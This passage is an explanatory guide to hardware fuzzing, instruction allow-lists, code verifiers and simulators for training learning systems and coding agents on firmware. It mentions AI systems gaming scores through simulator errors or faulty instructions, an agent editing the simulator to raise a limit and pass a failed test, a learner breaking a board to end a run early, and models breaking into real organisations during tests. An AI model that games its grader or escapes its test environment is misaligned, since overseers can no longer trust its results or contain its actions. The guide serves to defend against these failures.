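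Testing with large numbers of partly random inputs is called fuzzing. For RISCover's fuzzing, Thomas and colleagues counted how often each instruction occurred in 84,164 software packages and made the rare ones more likely to appear in a test. The tool also tries numbers that no published list assigns to an instruction.

The researchers tested eight processors from three makers and found the most serious fault, GhostWrite, within the first second of testing. An instruction that should copy several values to memory caused a memory error on T-Head's C906 processor, but the same company's C910 kept running without reporting one. When the researchers then varied the register values by hand, the kernel crashed.

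The C910 treated the address in the instruction as a physical address, which refers directly to a location in the hardware. Programs normally use virtual addresses, which the processor translates so that the kernel can keep each program in its own memory. With GhostWrite, any program could write a byte of its choice anywhere in memory, including into the kernel, and to the registers of attached devices. Thomas and colleagues confirmed with a voltmeter that they could change the state of the board's output pins. If a heater had been connected to one of those pins, an unprivileged program could have turned it on.

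RISCover also found three faults that halt processors. It took 2 minutes to find the one in the C906, 15 minutes for the C908 and 50 minutes for SpacemiT's X60. Halting the C906 takes a sequence of three instructions, so a search that tries instructions one at a time would miss the fault. An unprivileged program could halt the C906 even from inside a container, which normally isolates the program from the rest of the system.

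A processor that accepts many undocumented instructions is not necessarily dangerous. SiFive's P550 accepts 41,943,072 undocumented codes, but they appear to duplicate ordinary operations such as shifting bits. Thomas and colleagues suspect the cause is incomplete decoding, as in the 6800.

Searching a simulation of the chip's design is safer, but the design may not match the chip. T-Head's published source code for the C910 leaves out the vector instructions, which include GhostWrite, so simulating it could not reveal that fault. The C906's published design does contain its halting fault, and a simulation of it stopped as the real chip did. Simulation was also far slower, at 26 to 110 instructions a second for these two designs, compared with 18,194 on a real C906 and 59,205 on a C908.

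### Searching the example board

Neither search would run unchanged on the example board, because its microcontroller has no operating system to divide memory into pages. A developer can still adapt the idea on a spare microcontroller with no heater or settings memory attached. A small test program runs one code at a time and records every code that does not cause an "invalid instruction" error. If the chip uses two-byte and four-byte instructions and can test 10,000 codes a second, the 65,536 two-byte codes take about 7 seconds and the 4.3 billion four-byte codes take about 5 days. A separate timer has to reset the chip whenever a code halts it. The developer should expect to lose the chip, because the test program runs at full privilege and could accidentally set the protection bits.

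Searching the settings memory for undocumented commands is harder. The chip may not report an error when it receives an unknown command, and it may still respond normally after its contents are erased. The tester would have to read the whole memory before and after every trial, and would still miss a command that only shortened the chip's life. It is usually better to ask the maker what the unlisted codes do and avoid sending them in the meantime.

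### A language model that writes the tests

In all these searches, people chose the rules for generating tests. In *GenHuzz*, Wu, Rostami and colleagues (2025) had a learning system develop its own. They first trained a small language model, with about 12 million parameters, on five million randomly generated RISC-V instructions. This took about an hour on one graphics processor. The model could then write valid instructions but had not been trained to choose combinations likely to expose a fault.

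The model learns to write processor tests by reinforcement learning. A simulator runs each test on a processor design, and the model receives a small reward for valid instructions, a larger penalty for invalid ones, and an extra reward for exercising a large part of the design, with a bonus for a new record. To keep the model from repeating a few high-reward instructions, the system restores the original model and starts again when progress stops. A separate program compares each result with that of a reference simulator, and any disagreement may indicate a fault.

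Wu and colleagues ran GenHuzz on simulated designs of three open-source processors. It found ten previously unreported faults, some of which took up to six instructions to trigger. It exercised about as much of one design as earlier tools did, with 1% as many tests. The reward depends on seeing which parts of the design each test activates, so the method would not work on a finished chip whose design is secret. It would also miss many undocumented instructions, because the model writes in assembly language, the readable form of machine code, and a translator rejects anything invalid before it reaches the processor.

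GenHuzz was designed to find faults, but a learning system with another task could also come to depend on one. If a faulty instruction happened to raise the system's score, training would favour programs that use it.

### Permit known functions and refuse the rest

An allow-list specifies which functions the code may use and blocks everything else. If the list for the example board's settings memory contains only the six documented commands, it blocks the other 250, including any that nobody has investigated. Banning only the dangerous functions that a search has found can miss some. If the developer blocks ten harmful commands and there is an eleventh, a random search can still reach it in about 25 seconds.

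Leaving a command off an allow-list is also safer than leaving one off a ban list. If a useful command is missing from the allow-list, the code fails in testing and the developer can add it. But the developer may not learn that the ban list is missing a harmful command until a part fails.

The example board needs an allow-list at three levels. It can leave out even documented functions that the heater controller doesn't need.

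| What the code uses | Permitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Processor instructions | Documented instructions that the compiler normally produces | All other codes, including reserved ones |
| Control registers | Heater output, sensor input and one timer | All others, including those for flashing and the protection bits |
| Settings memory | Reading; saving the target temperature | The 250 undocumented commands; changes to the calibration values |

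An allow-list can make the code slower. The defence against GhostWrite, for example, is to turn off all the C910's vector instructions, which made copying memory up to 33% slower in tests by Thomas and colleagues. On the C908, the same step prevents the halting fault but slowed copying by up to 77%. The slowdown would hardly matter for a heater controller, but it might for a program that processes video. An allow-list also removes some of the strengths of evolutionary search, such as its ability to exploit features of a chip that its designers never described.

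### Check machine code before it runs

A tool that checks code against an instruction allow-list has to decode the code exactly as the processor will. This is difficult on x86, because the same bytes can form different instructions depending on where the processor starts. A program could jump into the middle of a permitted instruction and run a forbidden one from there. Arm's Cortex-M microcontrollers mix two-byte and four-byte instructions, so their code can have the same problem.

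Google's Native Client, published in 2009, let web pages run machine code in a browser. Before a program ran, a checker read its code from beginning to end and rejected it if any instruction was not permitted. A jump to a fixed address had to land at the start of an instruction that the checker had read.

Some jumps go to an address that the program calculates while running, so the checker cannot determine it in advance. Native Client therefore divided the code into 32-byte blocks and did not let any instruction cross a block boundary. Before each calculated jump, the program had to set the last five bits of the address to zero. The jump could then land only at the start of a block, which was also the start of a checked instruction. The program could not change its code after the check, and it could call the operating system only through a few fixed entry points.

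This method doesn't require trusting whoever wrote the code, because the checker rejects unsafe code even if it comes from a faulty compiler or a coding agent. The first version of the checker took fewer than 600 statements of C, short enough for a person to review. Google later dropped Native Client in favour of WebAssembly. WebAssembly programs use their own instruction set, which the browser translates into machine code.

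Linux takes a similar approach with eBPF, which lets users add small programs to a running kernel, for instance to filter network traffic. The programs are written in their own simple instruction set. The kernel checks each program, then usually translates it into the real processor's instructions. An eBPF program cannot express an undocumented processor instruction, so the translator will not produce one unless it is faulty.

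The eBPF verifier also checks what a program does with memory. It follows every possible path through the code and tracks what each register could contain, such as an address or a number within a certain range. Suppose a program uses a byte from a network packet to choose an entry in a table of 16. The byte could be anything from 0 to 255, so the verifier rejects the program unless it tests the byte first and uses the table only when the byte is below 16. The verifier also rejects loops that it can't show will end, and it limits each program to certain kernel functions.

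Such a check could protect the example board's registers. The learning system would write its control program in a small language with three functions, which read the temperature, set the heater's power and save the target temperature. The developer would write the fixed code that carries them out. Since the language cannot express a write to any address these functions don't use, the learning system could not reach the protection bits through it. But the system could no longer write drivers or change how the board starts, so this arrangement is better suited to a learning system that designs controllers than to one that writes whole firmware images.

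### What the searches and checks miss

No amount of fuzzing can prove that a chip has no hidden functions. *You Find What You Seek* (Abarajithan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 52 tools for fuzzing hardware and concluded that a search finds only faults that it can reach, recognise and prioritise before its time or money runs out. Domas's search checked lengths and errors, while RISCover compared errors, registers and memory. Neither would detect that an instruction made the chip draw too much current. Comparing processors also misses faults that they all share, and processors from the same maker are more likely to share faults.

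A permitted instruction can be faulty too. Thomas and colleagues found that a RISC-V board, the BeagleV-Fire, sometimes stored −1 when a program told it to store zero at an address not aligned with the memory's normal divisions. An error in the board's firmware caused this, and an update has since fixed it. On the C910, reading from address zero can lock the processor when that address is connected to real memory. Any useful allow-list would include instructions that read and write memory, just as one for CD-ROM drives might well have included FLUSH_CACHE.

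Some of these faults can be fixed only by replacing the chip. The sequence that halts the C906 uses extra instructions that T-Head added, and Thomas and colleagues could not turn those instructions off. A check before the code runs could reject the sequence, but only after somebody has discovered it.

Native Client had a similar problem. Its list of permitted instructions included a seemingly harmless one that removes data from the processor's cache, a small fast memory, so that the next read has to go to main memory. On some memory chips, repeatedly reading the same places makes neighbouring cells lose charge and change their values. In 2015, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google used this effect to escape from Native Client by altering code that the checker had already approved. Google then removed the instruction from the list.

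Errors in the checker have the same effect. In 2020, the security researcher Manfred Paul showed that the eBPF verifier miscalculated the range of some numbers, so it accepted a program that could read and write outside its permitted memory. He used this to take control of a Linux machine. A checker for the example board could be far simpler than the eBPF verifier, which would leave less room for such mistakes.

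Code can do harm with the functions it is allowed to use, even if the checker is perfect and the chip has no faults. On the example board, full power is safe for a short time but can cause overheating if it continues. A limit on each command would not prevent this, so the board still needs its thermal cut-out.

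## Build a simulated machine for the learning system to work on

A learning system makes many bad attempts before it makes good ones, and an allow-list stops only some of the bad ones. The system should make its early attempts on a simulated machine, where restarting the simulation restores a burnt-out board.

The developer has to decide how much of the real machine to simulate. A more detailed simulation exposes more faults, but it takes longer to build and runs more slowly. Feng (2026), in *Fuzzing Techniques for Automated Vulnerability Detection in IoT Firmware*, compares the main ways of running firmware for tests and finds that none is both fast and completely accurate. A sensible compromise is to run most attempts in a rough simulation, then test the few programs that do well in a detailed one.

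### Control code on a PC

The fastest kind of simulation leaves out the microcontroller. The developer takes the control function out of the firmware, compiles it for a PC and writes short substitutes for the functions that read the sensor and switch the heater. If the substitutes update the block's temperature every 10 ms, a 135-second warm-up takes 13,500 steps. At a microsecond per step, simulating one warm-up for each of 1,000 candidate controllers takes 13.5 seconds, compared with 37.5 hours of heating on the real board.

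This is enough to catch a controller that compares two numbers the wrong way round and heats a block that is already hot. PC tools can also detect writes outside the memory that a program has reserved. But the code never reads or writes a real register, so the test can't catch a wrong address or bit. Feng points out that many firmware bugs appear only when a function runs in its real surroundings, for instance because it misuses a hardware buffer or two tasks run in an unexpected order.

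Arithmetic can differ too. Some compilers for small microcontrollers use 16-bit integers, which go no higher than 32,767, while a PC normally uses 32 bits. If the code multiplies a sensor reading of 700 by 50, the PC gets 35,000 and the microcontroller will usually get −30,536. A controller that treated this as a very low temperature would turn the heater fully on.

### The finished binary in an emulator

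The next step up is to use an emulator to run the binary image that the developer would flash to the hardware. QEMU imitates many kinds of processor, and Renode was designed for embedded boards. Because the emulator runs the compiler's output, it exposes the integer fault above, along with crashes and jumps to wrong addresses.

Feng puts the overhead of full emulation at more than 1,300%, so a program takes more than 14 times as long to run. A fast PC can make up for much of that when the real chip is a slow microcontroller. Setting up the emulator for a particular chip is a bigger difficulty than the slowdown. Timing also remains approximate, because this kind of emulator usually counts instructions rather than the clock cycles each one takes.

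An emulator on its own may imitate only the processor core. According to Microchip's *No Peripheral Support Limitations*, the company's simulator executes instructions for some devices without simulating their peripherals. A heater controller could run there without an error, but no simulated heater would respond to its commands.

### Peripherals, circuit and heat

The next level adds a model of each peripheral, a small program that keeps the device's registers, changes its state in response to commands and returns the bytes the real chip would return. A model of the settings memory, for example, would store values and count writes. This level catches firmware that sends a command in the wrong format or fails to switch a sensor on. It misses any behavior the developer left out of the models, and someone has to write each model from a datasheet.

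Some research tools avoid that work. Feng describes P2IM, which guesses the purpose of each register from how the firmware uses it and supplies arbitrary values whenever the firmware reads data. This gets unfamiliar firmware running and can reveal crashes, but it is no use for training a heater controller, because the arbitrary temperatures don't rise when the heater comes on.

Peripheral models usually treat a wire as carrying either 0 or 1. If two outputs drive the example board's sensor wire in opposite directions, such a model may use one of the two values. A circuit solver calculates voltages and currents from the components and their connections, so it can find the 66 mA that would flow through the two pins. The developer has to supply the circuit in a form the solver can read, with realistic resistances, and each new calculation takes time.

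The heater also needs a model of the block. At every step, the program works out the net heat in joules and divides by the 90 joules that warm the block by one kelvin:

new temperature = old temperature + (heater power − 0.3 × degrees above room temperature) × step length / 90

A simulated sensor should lag behind the block, as real sensors do. Suppose its reading follows the temperature with a time constant of 10 seconds. The room is at 25 °C, and a controller heats at full power until the sensor reads 78 °C. By then the block is at about 80.7 °C, over its limit. In a simulation without the lag, the controller would have passed the test. The developer must measure the heat loss and the lag on a real board to get these numbers right. Even then, the equation leaves out draughts and loose mounts.

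### The chip's own design

The most detailed level of simulation models the circuits inside the chip, one clock cycle at a time, from the maker's design files. It can reveal faults in the processor itself, such as the one that can halt T-Head's C906, if the maker has published the design and the chip matches it.

It is also very slow. Suppose the example board's chip runs at 10 million cycles a second and the simulation runs at 10,000. One 135-second warm-up would then take 37.5 hours, and 1,000 candidates would take more than four years. Renode's *documentation* covers running the emulator together with a design simulator, so a developer could simulate one doubtful peripheral in detail and emulate the rest. That makes sense for checking a few finished programs, but not for learning.

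For the example board, an evolutionary search or a reinforcement learner could start with compiled control code and the heat equation. Its best programs would then have to run as finished binaries in a simulation of the peripherals, the circuit and the heat. A coding agent should start with this fuller simulation, because its typical mistakes involve the registers. The simulation can leave out the chip's design unless the search for undocumented instructions has found something suspicious.

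### EmbedGym puts most of the levels together

EmbedGym, the environment by Zhao and colleagues, covers four microcontrollers with three emulators (avr8js, QEMU and Renode) and runs the same binary that a developer would flash. The emulators share 41 peripheral models. Each emulator translates pin changes and bus messages into a common form, so the researchers had to write each sensor only once. A circuit solver, ngspice, recalculates the voltages whenever a pin, knob or button changes. Virtual Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices stand in for phones and servers. The researchers describe no model of a physical process such as heating. The agent or a test sets the temperature that a simulated sensor measures, so a developer would have to add the heat equation for the example board.

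A coding agent operates this machine with three text commands. "Set" changes a physical quantity such as temperature or light, "do" performs an action such as pressing a button, and "read" returns a pin level, the text on a display or the messages on a bus. The agent specifies when each command runs, such as 1,000 ms after the start.

Those times refer to the emulator's own clock. When the clock reaches a command's time, the system pauses the processor, carries out the command and lets the processor continue. A busy PC may slow the run but does not change its result. An earlier environment used the PC's clock and had to hold every input for two seconds to allow for delays, which ruled out tests of anything faster.

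EmbedGym starts the clock for each run when the developer's code starts, because chips take different amounts of time to reach that code after power-on. One chip takes 4 microseconds, and another takes 402 to 502 ms. If the clock started at power-on, a button press scheduled for 100 ms would arrive while the program was running on the first chip but before it had started on the second.

AI agents wrote most of the peripheral models. People first chose the datasheets and approved a specification for each part. One agent then wrote the model, while a second wrote tests without seeing the model's code and ran existing driver libraries on the model. This separation was meant to keep one agent from building the same misunderstanding into both the model and its tests. In a trial with 16 parts, building and checking a part with its tasks took 66 minutes and $7.94 per task on the first microcontroller.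 People spent a total of 4.6 minutes per task. If those figures hold for other boards, price is no longer a good reason to skip detailed peripheral models.

### A fault that looks like a normal reading

One EmbedGym task shows why a learning system must be able to change the inputs. The firmware must switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and ambient light every second and report both values. On its first attempt, the agent wrote the wrong control bit, so the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode.

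The code compiled without errors. When it ran, it kept reporting 0 for ultraviolet and 45,000 for ambient light. Those are plausible values indoors, where there is little ultraviolet, so an agent that sees only this output has no reason to look further.

Using the full set of commands, the agent set the simulated ultraviolet light to 1,500 and the ambient light to 49,380. Two seconds later, the firmware reported the new ambient value but still gave 0 for ultraviolet. The agent corrected the bit and reran the test, and the firmware reported 1,500.

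A fault on the example board could go unnoticed in the same way. If its firmware read the wrong register and always returned 25 °C, a test at room temperature would pass, but the heater would then never switch off. A developer can catch this by setting the simulated block to 70 °C and checking that the reading changes to match.

### How much active testing helped

To measure the effect, Zhao and colleagues ran eight language models on 598 programming tasks at three levels of feedback, for a total of 14,352 runs. At the first level, the model received only the compiler's messages. At the second, it could also run its program and read the text output. At the third, it could change inputs and inspect the simulated parts. Hidden tests checked the finished program, for example by setting a temperature, pressing a button and reading a display a second later.

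With compiler messages alone, the agents produced code that compiled in 99.7% of runs, but 19.9% of those programs failed the hidden tests. Text output raised the overall pass rate only from 79.9% to 80.8%. It helped agents fix 7.1% of the tasks, but they failed another 6.1% that they would otherwise have passed, partly because unchanging readings misled them. Active testing raised the pass rate to 89.1%, and every model improved.

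The agents also took more steps when they could test actively, about 19 per task instead of 14, so some of the gain could have come from the extra steps. But extra steps helped much less without active testing. In the 30 steps after a program first compiled, the pass rate rose by 4.5 points with compiler messages alone and by 18.2 points with active testing. The gain was largest for analogue sensors, where active testing fixed 83% of the programs that had failed with compiler messages alone, compared with 29% for text output. Active testing also let a cheaper model nearly match a more expensive one. GPT-6 Luna passed 89.0% of tasks with active testing at about a quarter of a cent per task, while Grok 4.6 passed 89.5% without it at 7.5 cents per task.

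The agents practised in the same simulator that graded them, so their scores could overstate how well the firmware would work on real boards. However, in a small sample, the simulator's results matched those from physical boards in nearly all cases.

Even so, many faults remained after active testing. In 43.1% of the remaining failures, the agent overlooked an error visible in its own test results. In another 34.9%, it tried only ordinary inputs. An agent that overlooks a wrong reading may also overlook a warning about excess current, so the simulated board itself has to act on the warning.

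### Two environments that leave out the wiring

*Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* focuses more on the physical process and less on the electronics. Its firmware runs on an emulated ESP32, a common microcontroller with Wi-Fi, and controls one of five simulated processes, such as a tank or a heated chamber. Seven models attempted the five tasks under four kinds of feedback, three times each, making 420 runs.

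Some of these tasks include limits like those in a damage list. In the heated chamber, the firmware should heat below 47 °C and stop above 52 °C, but the temperature responds with a delay and must never exceed 56 °C. A controller with the right thresholds can still fail by switching off too late. In another task, the firmware must not run a compressor while a vent is open, though each command is acceptable alone.

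The firmware receives lines of text such as "SENSE TEMP 47" and answers with lines such as "ACT HEATER OFF", rather than reading a sensor or setting a pin. A program could pass every test and still be unable to operate a real heater, because it has never had to configure the pin. The study also leaves sensor jitter, communication delays and disturbances at power-on to later work on real hardware.

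Its most useful result for someone building a simulator is that more runs passed when the agents got feedback on their submissions. Across all seven models, 37 of 105 runs passed when the agents had to submit without testing, and 39 passed when they could write and run their own tests. The number rose to 48 when the agents could resubmit and learned whether each attempt had passed the hidden tests, and to 56 when they also got details of each failure. The extra attempts in the last two conditions explain part of the difference, and each condition had only 15 runs per model. The results still suggest that weaker models repair code better when the simulator reports what failed than when they have to find out for themselves.

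Abtahi and Azim (2025), in *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching*, used QEMU mainly to look for security faults. GPT-4 wrote firmware for FreeRTOS, a small operating system for microcontrollers. Their tools sent random input to the running firmware, analysed its source code and searched its logs for signs of faults, such as the word "overflow" or a missed deadline. GPT-4 then used the error reports to correct the code. It fixed 67.3% of the vulnerabilities the tests found, or 92.4% with the help of three specialised agents.

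Both percentages leave out any vulnerability that the tests did not find. The search relied on familiar patterns, and firmware can damage a part without writing anything to a log. Abtahi and Azim also acknowledge that their virtual setup hides the details of reading and writing device registers and cannot fully reproduce timing. They report that the longest run of a critical task fell from 12.8 to 8.6 ms, but these times come from an emulator and might differ on a real chip.

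Of the three environments, only EmbedGym would expose the wrong bit in the light sensor. Its tests check whether a device performs its task, but Zhao and colleagues don't describe any tests for current, heat or wear, so a developer who needs those has to add them.

### Stop the run when a real board would break

Ordinary emulators tend not to show the damage code would do to real hardware, because they are designed to keep software running. According to Renode's *Peripheral modeling guide*, writing to an address with no peripheral has no effect and reading from it returns 0, and Renode only logs a warning in either case. By default, a simulated register also stores whatever the code writes to it, even if nobody has programmed the write to do anything. Code that would permanently disable the programming port on real hardware could therefore run to the end and earn a high score.

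The same guide recommends modelling only the registers that the software uses, since the developer cannot test the others. This is good advice for a finished program, but the next program from a learning system may use any register, including those the developer left out. A simulated board for learning should therefore stop when a program tries to access anything the board does not model.

Turning that rule on immediately would probably stop even good firmware, because it sets up clocks and other parts of the chip as it starts. The developer can first run firmware known to work and record everything it touches. QEMU has a dummy device for this, which Maydell (2017) introduced in *"unimplemented" device for debug logging* to show developers which missing parts a program tried to use. Each log entry gives the device's name, the size of the access, its position within the device and any value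 written. At the time, QEMU also ignored writes to empty addresses and returned zeros for reads by default. The developer then models each register in the log or marks it as harmless, and sets the simulator to stop at any other access.

Other checks come directly from the damage list. Renode can call a function the developer chooses whenever code writes to a register, so a write that turns a pin into an output can trigger a calculation of the current. The example board needs the following checks.

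| What the simulated board tracks | When it stops the run |
|---|---|
| Current between two outputs on the sensor wire | Above 25 mA |
| Temperature of the block | Above 80 °C |
| On-off cycles of the heater transistor | Above 37,500 a second |
| Writes to the settings memory | More than one in a ten-minute run |
| Commands to the settings memory | Any of the 250 undocumented codes, or a change to the calibration |
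| Bootloader and protection bits | Any write or erasure |
| Processor instructions | Any that the allow-list does not contain |
| All other registers | Any access without a model |

Each on-off cycle of the transistor loses about 13.3 microjoules as heat, so the loss reaches the permitted 1 W at 75,000 cycles a second. The table allows half that rate. The settings memory needs a stricter limit than the maker's rating of 100,000 writes, because firmware that saved a value 100 times a second would make only 60,000 writes in a ten-minute run and stay within the rating. Spreading the 100,000 writes over ten years allows about 27 a day, or one every 53 minutes.

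The temperature check has to use the block's temperature calculated by the heat equation. If it used the sensor reading that the firmware receives, a wrong calibration value could give both the check and the firmware the wrong temperature.

The simulated machine should also check for memory errors. A PC program often crashes after a stray write, but Feng notes that firmware may carry on with corrupted data. An emulator can monitor the memory regions that the code should never write to and stop at the first attempt to write there.

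A check that stops a run should save the simulated time, the address of the instruction, the register and value involved, and the last few hundred accesses. A coding agent can use this information to correct its program, just as agents in the closed-loop benchmark benefited from details of their failures. The developer can also use it to see which harms the learning system repeatedly runs into.

The developer must also decide how a stopped run affects the score. If damage only subtracts points, the search may favour runs that cause damage but achieve better control. It is safer to rank every run that caused damage below every run that did not. Reinforcement learning needs particular care because stopping early can improve the learner's score. Suppose the learner loses one point per second for every kelvin between the block and the target. A ten-minute run that stays 60 K off loses 36,000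 points. If damage ends the run and loses only 1,000, a policy that cannot yet control the temperature scores better by breaking the board at once. The penalty for damage has to be larger than the most points a complete run can lose.

### Start each run from the same state

The simulated machine has to return to a known state after each run. A reset sets the processor and peripherals to their power-on values, but it must also cool the block, clear the sensor's lag and restore the contents of the settings memory. Otherwise, if one controller overheats the block, the next controller starts with a hot block and its score is affected by the previous run. EmbedGym resets its peripherals, databases and virtual Bluetooth devices before every interactive run for this reason.

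A snapshot saves time by storing the complete state of the machine at a later moment, usually just after startup. On the slowest of EmbedGym's chips, startup takes about 0.45 seconds of simulated time. At real-time speed, startup alone would take 5.2 days over a million short trials, and a snapshot avoids nearly all of that. The snapshot has to include the physical model as well as the processor's memory. Trials that start from a snapshot don't test the startup code, so the best programs should run again from power-on before they leave the simulator.

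Some faults depend on exactly when an input or interrupt arrives, so they may not recur when a developer runs the program again. QEMU can record a run and replay it exactly, including the memory, device state and clocks. It counts the instructions between outside events and delivers each event at the same count during the replay. A developer can then replay a rare overcurrent as often as necessary to find its cause.

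### Cut the simulator off from real systems

The simulator protects real hardware only if the code inside it cannot reach that hardware. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests whose environments were mistakenly connected to real systems. With the example board, an agent could flash a physical chip if someone forgot to unplug the USB cable to a hardware programmer.

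The simulator should therefore run on a computer that has no boards attached, holds no passwords or keys for other systems, and is disconnected from the network. If the firmware has to communicate, it can use virtual servers like those in EmbedGym. The learning system also needs to be separate from the simulator, since an agent that can edit the simulator's files could pass a test it had failed by raising the temperature limit. EmbedGym runs the agent and the simulator in different containers, which exchange only the program, the timed commands and the results. But its agents had to find and install driver libraries themselves, so they presumably had some internet access. A developer can download the necessary libraries beforehand and block that access.

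Some systems that look like simulations include real parts. Feng describes systems that emulate the processor but pass certain register accesses on to a physical device, because nobody has a good model of it. He lists hardware damage as one of their drawbacks. An untested program can overheat a real part, so these systems belong with the guarded hardware, after the audit.

A similar mix-up could happen by accident. Zhao and colleagues point out that a test bench with a physical board could accept the same three commands as EmbedGym, so an agent could use it unchanged. This will be convenient when the code moves to real hardware, but during learning, one wrong network address could send thousands of untested programs to a real heater. The physical bench should require a separate password, and a person should have to switch on its power by hand.

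## Measure how the simulated machine differs from the real one

A program that works in the simulated machine may fail on the real one, because no simulation copies a machine exactly. This simulation gap has three main sources. The emulator may carry out an instruction differently from the processor, the model of a peripheral may be wrong or incomplete, and the equations for heat or motion may leave out something important. A developer has to measure these separately, because comparing how the emulator and the processor carry out instructions does not test whether the heat equations correctly predict how fast an aluminium block warms up.

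The direction of an error matters as well as its size. A simulator that is stricter than the real machine only wastes time by rejecting some good programs, but one that is too lenient passes programs that will fail on the real board or damage it.

### Instructions

In *Automatically Locating ARM Instructions Deviation between Real Devices and CPU Emulators*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran the same instructions in QEMU and on four boards with different generations of Arm processor. They could not try all 4.3 billion 32-bit codes, so they chose tests using Arm's machine-readable description of its instructions. The description includes the conditions that change what an instruction does, such as whether two of its registers are the same. For each condition, a program worked out one case that met it and one that did not. The program produced about 2.77 million tests in under four minutes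 and covered every instruction in the description. The same number of random codes covered only about half of the instructions.

Each test set the registers to known values, ran one instruction and recorded any error or change to registers or memory. QEMU and a real processor gave different results on 155,642 of the tests, or 5.6%. The tests concentrated on unusual cases, so an ordinary program would produce far fewer differences.

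More than 99% of the differences involved instructions whose result Arm's manual does not fully specify. For example, one instruction stores a register's value in memory and then updates the register that holds the address. If a program uses the same register for the value and the address, the result is listed in the manual as unpredictable, so chip makers and emulator developers can each choose what happens. Compilers normally avoid such instructions, but a search that alters machine code directly will produce them. An allow-list that excludes them would remove nearly all the differences in this study.

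Four bugs in QEMU, all confirmed by its developers, caused another 586 differences. One affected some common instructions that read or write memory. A real processor reports an error if the address is not a multiple of the required size, but QEMU did not check this and carried out the instruction anyway.

QEMU missed errors far more often than it raised false ones. In 42.1% of the differences, an instruction caused an error on the real processor but ran normally in QEMU, and the reverse happened in only 4.6%. In most of the others, both raised an error, but not the same one. These boards had larger processors than a typical microcontroller, and the tests ran without special privileges, so the percentages may not hold for firmware.

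A program can use these differences to detect an emulator. Jiang and colleagues wrote apps that used them to distinguish the emulator from all 12 phones they tried. A learned program could come to depend on the same differences by accident.

Domas found that emulators can also misread where instructions begin. QEMU and several disassemblers used the wrong length for certain jump instructions on Intel processors, probably because AMD processors treat them differently. A tool that gets one length wrong starts reading the next instruction in the wrong place. To demonstrate this, Domas wrote a program that appeared harmless in QEMU but ran different code on a real chip. The disassemblers did not show that code either, so a person auditing the program with one of them could have approved it.

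More recently, Chesser, Quirk and colleagues (*InSPECtor*, 2026) checked the processor descriptions in Ghidra, a popular tool for analysing machine code. Several emulators rely on the same descriptions, so one mistake can affect many tools. The researchers compared descriptions of five processor families with real chips and found 125 bugs. Tracing each bug took a person about four hours.

The description of the MSP430, a family of small microcontrollers, had the most bugs, with 35. One concerned an instruction that reads from the address in a register and then increases that address. If the instruction also uses this register to work out where to write, the real chip uses the increased address, but the description used the old one. An emulator based on the description would therefore write to the wrong place. Other bugs were harder to trigger, such as one where an x86 instruction turned 255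 into 0 but handled every other input correctly.

Testing a microcontroller this way is slow. Chesser and colleagues ran about 176,000 tests a second on x86 processors, but only one every six seconds on an MSP430. The microcontroller had no memory protection, so any test could change a control register, and the researchers had to fully reset the chip each time. At that rate, their 124,712 MSP430 tests would take almost nine days.

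The developer of the example board can save time by testing only the instructions on the allow-list. If the firmware uses 60 instructions and each needs 20 tests, the comparison takes about two hours at the MSP430's speed.

### Peripherals

Zhao and colleagues tested how well EmbedGym's peripheral models match real parts, using 30 programming tasks. For each task, they took one program that had passed in the simulator and one that had failed, wired up the circuit, and ran both programs on physical boards. The results matched those from the simulator for 59 of the 60 programs (98.3%). All 30 passing programs worked, and 29 of the 30 failing programs showed the same fault as in the simulator.

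A sample of 60 leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the true rate of agreement is p, the chance of at least 59 agreements is

p^60 + 60 × p^59 × (1 − p)

This chance falls to 2.5% when p is about 91.1%, which is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. The upper end is almost 100%. The true rate of disagreement could therefore be as high as one program in 11. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats the 60 results as independent even though the two programs for each task shared a circuit.

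Before flashing a board, a developer mainly wants to know how often a program that passes in simulation will fail on hardware. None of the 30 programs that passed in simulation failed on hardware. But if the true failure rate were 10%, a sample of 30 would still contain no failures about 4% of the time (0.9^30).

The one disagreement involved a compass chip. According to its datasheet, the chip keeps its old readings until the program has read all three axes. The simulator followed the datasheet, and because the program read only two axes, the simulated heading never changed. The faulty program worked on the physical board, which had a compatible clone of the chip without this restriction. The firmware would stop working if someone later replaced the clone with the original chip, so the developer should record exactly which parts the comparison used.

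Zhao and colleagues had already corrected many errors in the simulator before this comparison. They had AI agents attempt each new task without seeing its hidden tests. If a correct program failed, another agent traced the problem to the task, the tests or the peripheral model and repaired it. This method works well for finding errors that make correct programs fail, but less well for finding model errors that let faulty programs pass, because nobody investigates a program that has passed.

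The model of the example board's settings memory could have an error of this kind. Suppose the real chip takes 5 ms to store a value and doesn't respond to commands while it does so, but the model stores the value instantly. Firmware that saves the target temperature and immediately reads it back would pass in simulation and fail on the board. Correct firmware waits for the chip and works on both, so running it doesn't reveal the error. The developer also has to run some deliberately faulty programs and check that they fail the same way on both machines.

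### Heat and motion

The physical model can be wrong even if the instructions and peripherals are right. In *Reinforcement Learning on Hardware, explained by Brian Douglas*, Douglas trained a controller to balance a pendulum on a motor-driven arm. After about 1,200 attempts in simulation, it held the pendulum steady. On the real device, it still balanced the pendulum, but with a slight wobble. Training another controller directly on the device took several hours and almost 1,500 attempts, some of which knocked the pendulum into the power cord, and that controller wobbled noticeably. The demonstration comes from MathWorks, which sells simulation software, but it shows that an imperfect model can be good enough to train a working controller.

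A small wobble does no harm to a pendulum, but a small temperature error can damage a heater that works close to its limit. With the example board's 10-second sensor lag,

change in the reading per second = (block temperature − reading) / 10

When the block warms steadily, the reading eventually rises at the same rate as the block's temperature. At 0.44 K/s, the reading is then 0.44 K/s × 10 s = 4.4 K too low, so a reading of 78 °C means the block is at 82.4 °C.

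This calculation ignores heat lost to the air, which slows the warming as the block gets hotter. With a loss of 0.3 W per kelvin, the error peaks at about 4 K and falls to 2.7 K near the limit. The developer should still plan for 4.4 K, because a better-insulated block would have an error close to that. A controller that heats at full power should therefore switch off at a reading of 75.6 °C or lower.

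This error doesn't appear in a simulation without the lag, and it is easy to miss on the real board if the slow sensor is the only thermometer. One clue is that the reading keeps rising after the heater switches off.

### Why learning makes the gap worse

A simulator can be good enough to test a program that a person wrote but not good enough to train a learning system. The person does not choose the program for its score in the simulator, so the simulator's errors may raise or lower that score. A learning system tries many programs and keeps those with the highest scores, including any that score highly because of errors in the simulator.

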